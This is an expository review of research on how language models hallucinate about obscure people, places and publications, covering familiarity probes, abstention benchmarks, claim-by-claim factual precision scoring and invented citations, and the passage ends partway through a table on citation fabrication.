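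A model may misjudge statements because there is no pattern to learn, as with birthdays, or because its design can't capture the pattern. An old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two can't determine whether "out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", however much text it is trained on. Current models have trouble counting the letters in a word because they process tokens instead of letters. Kalai and colleagues think this second problem, a design that can't capture the pattern, may also explain many invented references, since few publications should appear only once in the training data.

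## Whether models notice that a subject is obscure

A model would invent fewer answers if it abstained whenever it lacked the facts. To do this, it has to detect that a name is unfamiliar or, better still, that it lacks the particular fact, and then say so. A model can do one of these things without the others. It may rate Dante as very famous but have no record of which guild he belonged to. It may also detect that an organist's name is unfamiliar and still write a confident biography of him.

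### Judging how famous a name is

Models can tell famous names from obscure ones quite well. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this with two OLMo 3 models, whose training text is public. They searched all 7.4 trillion tokens of that text for the names of 25,000 random Wikidata entities, 5,000 each for people, places, organisations, artworks and products. For each type, they kept the 200 entities with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most. They then asked the models either to score an entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000 or to say which of two was more popular, and used the comparisons to rank the entities.

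The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the number of mentions. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Measure | All entities | Fewest mentions | Most mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Scores from the 7B model | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Comparisons by the 7B model | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
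| Scores from the 32B model | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Comparisons by the 32B model | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The figures for all entities overstate how well the models rank them, because the selection leaves out the middle 92% of each sample. A model that put every entity in the correct half and ordered each half at random would reach 0.75. Within the obscure half, the models' rankings follow the counts only weakly, though better than page views do. Errors in the counts may explain part of this, since a few mentions of a namesake can move a rare entity far up the list.

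Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than Wikipedia popularity. But all their correlations are with exposure, and they don't correlate the judgements with page views, so their results don't establish this conclusion.

General fame may also differ from what a particular model has stored. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models an open question about each of 4,685 entities, including researchers, medallists, athletes and software projects. A model counted as recognising an entity if it gave at least one specific, correct fact that the question did not give away. An entity's *NameRank* is the share of models that recognise it. Working researchers averaged 0.40, and gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 0.12. People can be much less well known than their work. The software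 library Tianshou scored 0.78, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22.

Li and Shi then showed three of the models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) 3,350 pairs of names and asked each model which of the two it knew more about. The resulting rankings correlated with NameRank at 0.53 to 0.61, but with each model's own record, among the entities it knew, at only −0.09 to 0.04. The three models' rankings correlated with one another at about 0.90. Li and Shi conclude that the rankings reflected general fame instead of each model's own knowledge.

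The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. A model's record is a grade for how much of a reference description it covered in a single response. Some descriptions are harder to match than others, and Li and Shi say that the grade does not measure the depth of a model's knowledge about an entity. Even a model with perfect knowledge of its own limits might therefore not show much higher correlations.

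### Signs of unfamiliarity inside the model

A model's internal state may contain information about what it knows that does not appear in its answers. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested this with 1,440 Polish names. 1,200 belonged to real athletes, writers, musicians and cities, spread evenly over ten levels of page views, and 240 were invented. Brzezinka recorded each model's internal state at the last token of a question like "Who is X?", before the model had written anything, and then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to tell the states for well-known subjects from those for invented ones.

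In tests on four models, the probe gave a real entity a higher familiarity score than an invented one in 86% to 93% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Spelling may explain part of this, because a classifier given only the letters of each name reached 79%.

The scores also rose with page views, but mainly in models with extra training on Polish. In those models the rank correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57, compared with at most 0.11 in the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models. The extra training seems to be the cause. The correlation was 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 for a version trained further on Polish. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, it rose from 0.10 to 0.28 after similar training. In Bielik 11B, a Polish model, accuracy rose along with familiarity, from 6% for the least-viewed tenth of subjects to 68% for the most-viewed tenth.

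Models can still give wrong answers about familiar subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides errors by whether the model relied on stored information about the subject. A model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace is probably using a real association between him and the city, though not the one asked about, while a model that gives Portland as the birthplace of an unknown Brenda Johnston is probably naming a plausible city.

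To separate these cases, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They counted an error as tied to the subject if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and as untied otherwise. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, with subjects grouped by page views. The last column is calculated from the others.

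| Subjects | Right | Wrong, tied to the subject | Wrong, untied | Tied, as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular band | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| Most popular band | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

Nearly all the answers about obscure subjects were therefore inventions unconnected to the subject. For popular subjects, more than a quarter of the errors came from associations with the subject.

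Cheang and colleagues then tested how well different signals separate errors from correct answers. The figures below give the share of pairs, each with one correct answer and one error, that a signal ranks correctly, so 50% is chance.

| Signal | Correct answers against untied errors | Correct answers against tied errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the last token of the question | 93% | 69% |
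| Probability of the answer | 86% | 49% |
| Page views of the subject | 87% | 48% |

Tied errors look much like recalled facts inside the model. This is partly by definition, since an error counts as tied only if it depends on the subject's name at least as much as a typical correct answer does. But the similarity also appeared in tests that did not use attention. For instance, Cheang and colleagues found that corrupting the model's internal state at the subject's name disturbed tied errors about as much as correct answers, and untied errors much less.

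### Self-knowledge or fame

These signals could reflect only how common a name is. Page views, which come from outside the model, separated correct answers from untied errors almost as well as the best internal signal (87% against 93%). This is expected because most correct answers concern popular subjects and most untied errors concern obscure ones.

Better evidence comes from cases where a model knows the less famous of two entities. Li and Shi looked at pairs in which a model had recognised only one of the two entities. The models picked that entity in 63% to 74% of these pairs and the other in 9% to 14%, and otherwise mostly declined to choose. Fame could also explain this, because the entity a model knows is usually the more famous one. In a few pairs, however, it was the less famous one. A model going by fame alone should then choose the entity it did not know, but the models did so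 in at most 9% of these pairs and declined to choose in 35% to 64%. There were only 14 to 69 such pairs per model, so the exact shares are uncertain.

The same models almost never claimed to know someone who does not exist. Of 684 pairs that matched an invented name with an entity the model knew, a model preferred the invented name only once.

Brzezinka found that the probe's familiarity score helped to predict wrong answers from Bielik 11B and Qwen3 14B even after allowing for page views and the type of subject. This also suggests that the score reflects more than fame, though page views are a rough measure of what a model has read, and a probe could simply be a better one. Brzezinka reports that the probe beat page views at choosing which questions Bielik should answer. But the average error in this comparison was 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for page views, and since lower is better,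 these figures favor page views.

GPT-5 mini's abstentions in the guessing experiment by Kalai and colleagues are further evidence, because it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. However, a model that simply declined questions about obscure names might show a similar pattern.

Models thus appear to have some information, beyond an entity's general fame, about whether they have learned about it. There is much less evidence that they can detect which facts they lack about an entity they have learned well. For tied errors, page views did not help, and the best internal signal was right in only 69% of pairs. This makes a question about Dante's guild risky, because the famous name suggests that a model can answer it.

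### From unfamiliarity to abstention

A model also has to act on the signal. Brzezinka collected 1,600 answers from each of the four largest models, one per family, including 400 about invented names. Three never declined to answer, although a probe could read unfamiliarity from their internal states. The fourth, Gemma 4 12B, declined 44% of the time for real subjects and 62% for invented ones. It declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people but only 3% for cities, which Brzezinka interprets as special caution about biographies.

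Brzezinka then changed Gemma's internal state to test whether familiarity could control its refusals. Brzezinka subtracted Gemma's average state for obscure or invented athletes from its average state for well-known ones, which gave a direction of increasing familiarity. Without any change, Gemma declined to answer for 24% of the well-known athletes, 81% of the obscure ones and 64% of the invented ones. When Brzezinka pushed its state far enough towards unfamiliarity, Gemma declined for every well-known athlete. A push towards familiarity stopped all refusals, and Gemma wrote fluent biographies of people who do not exist. Random changes of the same size garbled the text without causing refusals.

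The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 42 athletes and Brzezinka used the same athletes to find the direction and to test it. Brzezinka also applied the change throughout each answer. The experiment therefore shows that familiarity can switch Gemma's refusals on and off, but not that they normally depend on it.

*PhantomBench* tests abstention on a much larger scale. It recombines parts of real names and terms into 62,411 new ones, such as "Methods in Intelligent Human" and "hemophilia lymphoma", and keeps only those that never appear in a public collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. Any response that does not abstain counts as a hallucination. The table gives hallucination rates for invented events, works and places, broken down by what the question asks.

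| Model | Whether it exists | What it means | Where it happened or originated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 16% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium effort | 4% | 58% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 36% |

GPT-OSS named a place in two thirds of cases when the question presupposed that the subject existed. Most real questions about obscure subjects, such as where a composer was born, presuppose this too.

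Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate for questions about places fell from 33% at 1.7 billion parameters to 16% at 14 billion, then rose to 43% at 32 billion. For Llama 3, it was 4% at 8 billion and 36% at 70 billion.

To test whether results for invented names carry over to real but rare ones, the researchers compared abstention rates for eight models across two sets of names and four types of question. Rates for invented names had a correlation of 0.755 with rates for rare names, which appear at most 15 times in the collection, but only 0.322 with rates for names that appear at least 500 times. Models that abstained more often on invented names thus usually abstained more often on rare ones too. But a correlation does not show that the two rates are equal, and the 64 comparisons involve only eight models. Abstaining on a rare subject can also be a mistake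 if the model has learned the fact.

The models with the lowest hallucination rates, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also abstained more often on common names, so part of their success comes from general caution. The researchers also read 64 responses that declined to answer and found false claims about related subjects in 17% of them.

The closed-book test by Jackson and colleagues shows how the strongest models now balance knowledge and caution, but it does not sort its specialist questions by rarity. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the Claude models led the overall index because they gave few wrong answers, while OpenAI's and xAI's models did well mainly through accuracy. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis still listed different models for the highest accuracy (GPT-5.5, at 57%) and the lowest hallucination rate (Grok 4.20, at 17%).

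The split persists on the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and an index score of 46. The index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is over two thirds of those it did not get right. That fraction is the hallucination rate, and it is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which leads the index with 54. These two figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong.

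Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but is not among the top three on the index, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier version of the test, at 1%.

### What a threshold saves and what it costs

A model that abstains below some level of familiarity will also withhold some correct answers. Cheang and colleagues measured how often this happened after they trained Llama 3 8B to refuse. The training data contained 1,000 questions on which the model had made untied errors, with each answer replaced by a refusal, and 1,000 questions it had answered correctly, with the answers unchanged. On new questions, the trained model refused 82% of those that had produced untied errors, 28% of those that had produced tied errors and 29.5% of those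 it had previously answered correctly.

These rates can serve as one setting of a familiarity threshold. The table applies them to 1,000 questions from each of the least and most popular bands, using the shares of right and wrong answers given earlier. The results are rounded.

| | Least popular, no threshold | Least popular, with threshold | Most popular, no threshold | Most popular, with threshold |
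|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 35 | 520 | 367 |
| Wrong, untied | 940 | 169 | 340 | 61 |
| Wrong, tied | 10 | 7 | 140 | 101 |
| No answer | 0 | 788 | 0 | 471 |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 5% | 17% | 52% | 69% |

For obscure subjects, the threshold prevents about 774 wrong answers and blocks 15 right ones, or 52 wrong answers prevented for each right answer blocked. For popular subjects, it prevents 318 wrong answers and blocks 153 right ones, or only about two for each.

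The calculation assumes that the refusal rates are the same in both bands, but the model probably withholds correct answers about obscure subjects more often, because their names are less familiar. This could not change the result much, because even if the threshold removed all 50 right answers in the least popular band, it would still prevent about 15 wrong answers for each right answer lost.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On a test with no penalty for errors, the threshold lowers the score in both bands. Kalai and colleagues criticise such tests for encouraging models to guess. The table below gives the scores if each right answer earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

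| Policy | Least popular band | Most popular band |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | −900 | 40 |
| Answer above the threshold | −141 | 205 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 |

With this penalty, the threshold helps with popular subjects but is still too lenient for obscure ones, where the model would do best not to answer. A stricter threshold would reduce the loss on obscure subjects but also withhold more correct answers about popular ones.

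No threshold handles tied errors well, and they make up 101 of the 162 wrong answers that remain in the popular band. When Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse tied errors instead of untied ones, it still refused only 33% of new questions of that type.

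## Long answers about well-known and little-known subjects

People often ask a model for a biography or a description instead of a single fact. A model that can't correctly name a composer's teacher can leave the teacher out and still write a useful paragraph. It can also add invented details, and a reader who recognises the first few statements as true may trust the rest. To judge a long answer, researchers need to know how much of it is right and how much it leaves out.

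### Scoring a biography claim by claim

The usual method comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. It has three steps:

1. Split the text into claims, which are short sentences with one piece of information each.
2. Check each claim against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia.
3. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

The result is the text's *factual precision*. A model's score is the average over all the subjects on which it did not abstain.

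Suppose a model writes ten claims about Anton Reiter, the invented village organist, and the source is an equally invented encyclopedia entry.

| Claim | Source | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Reiter was an organist | Agrees | Yes |
| He was Austrian | Agrees | Yes |
| He was born in 1841 | Gives 1843 | No |
| He was born in Linz | Agrees | Yes |
| He studied in Vienna | No mention | No |
| He studied the organ | Agrees | Yes |
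| His teacher was Anton Bruckner | No mention | No |
| He composed music | Agrees | Yes |
| He wrote two masses | Gives one mass | No |
| He died in 1907 | Agrees | Yes |

The source supports six of the ten claims, so the precision is 60%. A claim counts as unsupported if the source contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

Suppose another model writes only "Anton Reiter was an Austrian organist." Both claims in that sentence are supported, so its precision is 100%. This answer scores higher on this measure, although it tells the reader almost nothing.

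A second measure, *coverage*, is the share of the source's facts that appear in the answer. Researchers usually call it recall, the same word they use for producing a stored fact. If the entry on Reiter contains 20 facts, the long answer covers 6 of them (30%) and the short one covers 2 (10%). The F1 score combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage).

It is 0.40 for the long answer and 0.18 for the short one.

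Min and colleagues measured only precision, and they warn that it doesn't account for omitted facts. One of their examples is an accurate short biography of Mary I of England. It describes how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. In their automated tests, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 made about 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT about 37.

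### Early results for obscure subjects

For the main test, Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia articles, then had freelance fact-checkers judge the claims. ChatGPT's precision was 58% overall, ranging from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

Precision was also lower towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because early claims tend to cover nationality and profession, which appear most often in training text, and because an early mistake can lead to others. When asked about John Estes, for instance, one system described the actor William Estes, so every claim that followed was about the wrong person. A test with one-word answers can't detect errors that build up in this way.

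*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) was not limited to biographies or Wikipedia. Its roughly 7,900 subjects came from real conversations with chatbots and included software, companies and energy drinks. Fifteen models each wrote a paragraph about every subject. Because 52% of the subjects had no Wikipedia page among their sources, the researchers checked the paragraphs against up to ten web pages per subject.

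Zhao and colleagues measured ordinary precision and also used a strict score, which gives one point if every claim in the paragraph is right and zero if any claim is wrong or the model abstains. They treated a subject as rarer when a Llama model assigned its name a lower probability. Models without web search had much lower strict scores for rarer names. In a separate comparison, all eight models, including two with web search, did worse on subjects without a Wikipedia page.

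The study also shows that abstention can raise precision. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 93.4%, but it answered for only 73% of the subjects. GPT-4o scored 92.3% and answered for 95%. On the 5,891 subjects that all five leading models answered, GPT-4o scored 95.1% and Haiku 93.7%. Haiku's overall lead therefore came from skipping subjects that were hard for every model.

High precision still leaves errors in most paragraphs. On those shared subjects, only 39.7% of GPT-4o's paragraphs were fully correct. Its paragraphs averaged about 27 claims, so if errors were spread at random, only about 26% of paragraphs would have none (0.951²⁷). The actual share is higher, so the errors probably cluster in certain subjects.

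### Rivers, disasters and cars

In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) applied the method to GPT-5 and two small open models. Their test set, RiDiC, contains 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. Like Sun and colleagues, they divided each type into a head, torso and tail. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views in 2024. Among the rivers, the Yangtze is in the head, Java's Solo River in the torso and England's River Yare in the tail.

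The table shows factual precision for answers in English, checked against the subject's own Wikipedia page.

| Subjects and model | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, GPT-5 | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| Rivers, Llama 3 8B | 58% | 42% | 25% |
| Disasters, GPT-5 | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Disasters, Llama 3 8B | 72% | 70% | 43% |
| Cars, GPT-5 | 77% | 72% | 63% |
| Cars, Llama 3 8B | 53% | 48% | 32% |

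Qwen 2.5 7B, the other small model, was always within 5 points of Llama. GPT-5 was more precise than both in every band, and its precision fell less from the head to the tail (14 to 25 points, compared with 21 to 33 for Llama).

GPT-5 wrote almost as much about obscure subjects as about famous ones. It made about 30 claims per famous river and 27 per obscure one. At the precision in the table, that is about 8 unsupported claims for a famous river and 14 for an obscure one.

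These figures depend on the evidence used to check the claims. A language model judged each claim after reading the five most relevant paragraphs a search program found. Braslavski and colleagues repeated the check after letting the program search ten more Wikipedia pages per subject. The table gives the results for GPT-5.

| Subjects | Head, own page | Head, more pages | Tail, own page | Tail, more pages |
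|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 66% | 50% | 53% |
| Disasters | 88% | 76% | 63% | 62% |
| Cars | 77% | 67% | 63% | 59% |

The extra pages roughly halved the difference between head and tail, mainly by lowering the scores for famous subjects. Adding pages can't make a true claim false, so most of that drop probably reflects errors in the checking. Less relevant paragraphs from the extra pages may have displaced useful ones among the five. The direction of the trend is the same either way, but its size is uncertain.

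### Saying less about obscure subjects

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) measured both precision and coverage and found a different pattern for one model. They sorted subjects into three groups by their number of Wikidata statements and took 200 from each group. They used Wikipedia and up to 20 other web documents per subject as sources.

| Model and measure | 10–19 statements | 20–49 statements | 50 or more |
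|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4, coverage | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coverage | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Scout, coverage | 9% | 9% | 9% |

GPT-5.4 was slightly more precise about the least popular subjects than about the most popular ones, but this doesn't mean that it knew more about them. The prompt allowed a list of 50 to 100 facts or more for a very popular subject but as few as 5 or 10 for a less popular one, and it required an empty list if the model did not know the subject. A model that follows these instructions can leave out its weakest guesses about obscure subjects.

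To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model could make 80 claims about a famous subject, 40 with an 80% chance of being right and 40 with a 40% chance. About an obscure subject, it could make 25 claims, 5 with an 80% chance of being right and 20 with a 25% chance. The sources contain 100 facts about the famous subject and 20 about the obscure one, and every true claim matches one of these facts.

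| Answer | Claims | True claims | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous subject, all claims | 80 | 48 | 60% | 48% |
| Obscure subject, all claims | 25 | 9 | 36% | 45% |
| Obscure subject, 5 best claims | 5 | 4 | 80% | 20% |

A model that makes every claim it can is much less precise about the obscure subject than about the famous one, as in the RiDiC results. If it instead keeps only its best claims about the obscure subject, its precision is higher there than for the famous one, and its lack of knowledge appears as low coverage.

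Other results from the same study support this explanation. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 78 of 100 names of things that do not exist, compared with 57 for DeepSeek and 9 for Llama 4 Scout. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 gave about 20 facts per subject and DeepSeek gave 37. DeepSeek therefore seems to have held back less, which would explain why its precision still rose with popularity.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows the trade-off within a single model. When Giordano and Razniewski raised its thinking effort from low to high, the model produced 23 facts per subject instead of 11. Its coverage rose from 17% to 31%, but its precision fell from 71% to 54%.

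The fall in GPT-5.4's precision may be partly due to chance. With 500 claims checked in each group, the margin of error on the 7-point difference is about 6 points. The true margin is wider, because claims about the same subject tend to be right or wrong together. Even the least popular subjects are not very obscure, since every subject had to have at least 10 Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters.

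None of the 20 models in the main experiment covered more than 35% of the facts in the sources. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 83%, but covered only 9%. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) audited a sample from about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles that three families of models wrote from memory, and likewise concludes that models fail more often by omitting facts than by getting them wrong. But coverage understates how much a model can recall, because 20 web documents contain many details that a sensible summary would leave out.

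### The wrong subject or the wrong details

A biography of the wrong person can get much the same precision score as a biography of the right person with many wrong details. The two-stage check by Robertson and colleagues distinguishes these errors. If an overview doesn't match the subject's description, the model probably lacks *breadth* of knowledge. If the overview matches but a requested fact is wrong or missing, the model lacks *depth*.

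Larger models improved much more in breadth than in depth. On average, the five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters described the wrong thing in 55% of the overviews they attempted, compared with 13% for the ten commercial models. In overviews that described the right thing, the open models got an average of 52% of the requested facts wrong, compared with 29% for the commercial models. GPT-5 described the wrong thing in 8% of the overviews it attempted and got 24% of the requested facts wrong in the rest.

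The second rate overstates how often the model invented facts, because it also counts facts the model left out. The first check relies on the similarity between two texts and agreed with human judgement only 79% of the time. Robertson and colleagues don't break these rates down by popularity, but the results still suggest what a strong model's errors about obscure subjects are likely to look like. For example, GPT-5.4 attributed the Donald L. Conner House to the architect Bruce Goff and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma. Both details were wrong, but neither would look odd in a description of a house.

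### When the source says too little

Sparse reference sources biased the claim check in *CommonWhy* against obscure subjects, and they also lower the measured factual precision of long answers about such subjects. In the Anton Reiter example, the encyclopedia entry mentions neither Vienna nor Bruckner. If a parish history confirmed both claims, the real precision would be 80% instead of 60%.

Min and colleagues estimated the size of this bias by searching the whole web for evidence of 30 unsupported ChatGPT claims about obscure people. They found 3 to be true, including the title of a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere. If the same share, 10%, of all unsupported claims about the most obscure people were true, ChatGPT's precision for them would rise from 16% to about 24%. Because the sample is small, the true share could be as high as 27%, but precision would still be only about 38%, less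 than half the 80% for the best-known people.

Zhao and colleagues reviewed claims from three models that the program had marked as unsupported, and found that 19% to 27% were not real mistakes. The program had failed to find the right evidence for some and had misread it for others. These figures cover all subjects together, so they don't show whether the problem is worse for rare ones.

Counting only contradicted claims as errors would avoid the problem, but it would make models look too accurate on obscure subjects, because a source with few facts contradicts fewer false claims. In the main experiment by Giordano and Razniewski, the sources supported 67% of GPT-5.4's claims and contradicted 5%, and the other 28% could not be settled from the sources. If the supported and contradicted claims were all judged correctly, the real precision is between 67% and 95%.

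Researchers can also leave out subjects with poor sources. Braslavski and colleagues excluded Wikipedia articles that editors had marked as incomplete, which removed 57% of the rivers with an English article. Zhao and colleagues dropped subjects for which they found no usable web page. These exclusions make the checks fairer but remove many of the most obscure subjects, on which models probably do worst.

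Another option is to check claims against more sources. In *LLMpedia*, an earlier paper on the encyclopedia that models wrote from memory, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) found that 43% of the encyclopedia's subjects had no Wikipedia article. They checked claims about these subjects against 133 selected websites, including government sites and academic publishers. Of the claims they could verify or refute, 57.6% were true. The rest of the text about these subjects remains unchecked.

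River length is a simpler test because it requires only one number from the source, so missing paragraphs could not explain a larger error in the tail. Braslavski and colleagues compared the lengths in the models' answers with those in Wikidata. GPT-5's typical error (the root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight) was 51 km for rivers in the head and 99 km for those in the tail, even though the tail rivers are generally shorter. Llama's error rose from 84 to 223 km. Part of the increase could come from mistakes in Wikidata, which listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long where Wikipedia gave 156.

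## Invented citations and references

People who ask a model for an essay or a literature review often want references too. A reference gives the authors, year, title, journal, volume, issue and page numbers of a work, and often a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the work online. Each field has one right value, and nobody could guess a page range from the other fields. If a model gets each of seven fields right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, only 48% of its references will be completely right (0.9⁷).

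Most works appear in few reference lists, but millions of lists format their references in much the same way. A model can therefore learn what a reference looks like without learning the details of a particular one, just as it can write a correctly formatted birthday for an organist it has never read about.

### A false reference made of real parts

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model named a 2010 journal article that does not exist, though most parts of the citation resemble something real.

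| Part | In the false reference | Closest real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | P. Chitturi, B. Raghunathan, R. Sciandra and J. Sikora | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, who wrote a 2007 paper on product preferences with Vijay Mahajan |
| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis", by Fader, Hardie and Lee (2005) |
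| Journal | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | A real journal, but both of the papers above appeared in the Journal of Marketing Research |
| Volume, issue and pages | 12(1), 1–10 | No known source |

The first two surnames belong to real co-authors, but both initials are wrong. The volume number also fits the year, since the journal published issue 3 of volume 9 in 2008 and issue 4 of volume 14 in 2013, so the first issue of volume 12 should date from about 2010. A marketing researcher could easily mistake the citation for a real paper they had missed.

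Niimi concludes that the model merged several real entries. The resemblances make this likely, although they can't prove which texts the model drew on.

### How accuracy rises with citations

Niimi then tested whether GPT-4.1 reproduces references more accurately when other works have cited them more often. Citation counts measure popularity, but they should track how often a reference appears in the training text more closely than page views do, because a citing paper usually prints the authors and title together. They are still imperfect, because some journals leave titles out of their reference lists, and many citing papers are behind paywalls and may be missing from the training text. Niimi also collected the counts in October 2025, 16 months after GPT-4.1's training data ends, so they include citations the model never saw.

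The model had to suggest five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science, without using a search engine. Niimi looked up all 100 on Google Scholar by hand. Fifteen were completely right, and 17 matched no known paper. The other 68 cited real papers but contained some wrong details.

For the real papers, a program compared each generated reference with the true one and gave the pair a similarity score, which is 1 for identical texts. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. The fitted line is

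similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations),

which gives 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations, 0.74 for one with 1,000 and 0.94 for one with 10,000. These scores make the references look better than they are. A reference with the wrong co-authors and page numbers still scored 0.80.

Niimi also reports two turning points. At about 90 citations, the model is said to start shifting from making up details to recalling them, and beyond about 1,200 it is said to reproduce references almost word for word. Neither figure is a firm threshold:

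- The figure of 90 is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, fitted after Niimi rescaled the scores so that the lowest in the sample became 0 and the highest became 1. A perfectly gradual rise would have a midpoint too, and a different worst reference would move it.
- The figure of 1,200 comes from the least-cited paper (1,248 citations) among the nearly perfect references. More citations did not guarantee a perfect reference. Four of the faulty references that Niimi prints are for papers with 2,613 to 19,612 citations.

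Niimi also split the 100 references at the median of 818 citations. A completely right reference scored 2 points, a partly wrong one 1 and an invented one 0. The more-cited group averaged 1.245 and the less-cited group 0.725. These averages imply groups of 49 and 51, so the comparison must include the 17 invented papers, even though they have no citations to count. If Niimi counted them as having zero citations, they all fell into the less-cited group and account for most of the gap. Among the real papers, 12 of 49 references in the more-cited group were completely right, compared with 3 of 34 in the less-cited group. The more-cited group did better here too, but chance could explain the difference.

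The correlation of 0.75 avoids this problem because it leaves out the invented papers. For the same reason, it measures only how well the model reproduces references to real papers and can't show when the model invents a paper. It covers 81 references, although 83 scored above zero. The sample is also small, comes from a single model and contains only papers that the model chose itself. Those papers have a median of 818 citations, so they provide little evidence about really obscure work.

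### Which details a model gets right

In an extended version of the study, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi checked seven fields in each of the 68 partly wrong references. The model got more fields right for highly cited papers. Accuracy for titles and first authors began to rise at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journals were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for famous papers.

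Niimi's explanation is that blogs, lecture notes and discussions mention a paper's title and first author, while the volume and pages rarely appear outside reference lists. If so, the volume and pages are like Dante's guild, rare details about a well-known subject. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) likewise reports, from a review of earlier studies, that titles are the most accurate field and DOIs the least. However, the way Niimi selected the references exaggerates the advantage of titles. Niimi counted a reference as real mainly because its title matched a known paper, so the 68 excluded references with unrecognisable titles.

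Only the publication year's accuracy had no relation to the citation count (r = 0.04). Niimi suggests that the model picks a year when the topic was popular. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for recent papers and included a sample entry with the year 2023. Niimi compares four faulty references with the real papers in detail. All four are dated 2023, but the real papers came out between 2020 and 2022.

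Some errors came from confusing similar papers. Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other researchers wrote surveys with similar titles. GPT-4.1 credited Goodfellow's group with a paper called "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Cheang and colleagues found similar errors about popular subjects, where a model relies on a real association but the wrong one.

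A model has even less training text to draw on when asked which papers cite a given work. Each citation may appear only once in that text, in the citing paper's reference list. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model could name the papers that cite each of 50 publications. A bibliographic database listed 638 citing papers. The model named 53, none of which matched those in the database.

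### Well-known and little-known topics

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) controlled the topic in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, whereas Niimi let the model choose which papers to name. In June 2025, they asked GPT-4o to write literature reviews on three mental disorders: major depression (widely known and heavily studied), binge eating disorder (less so) and body dysmorphic disorder (the least familiar). For each disorder, they requested a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments, each with at least 20 references. They then searched for all 176 references in several databases and, if necessary, in the journals.

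| Disorder | Invented, general review | Invented, specialised review | Invented, both | Completely right, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 6% | 60% |
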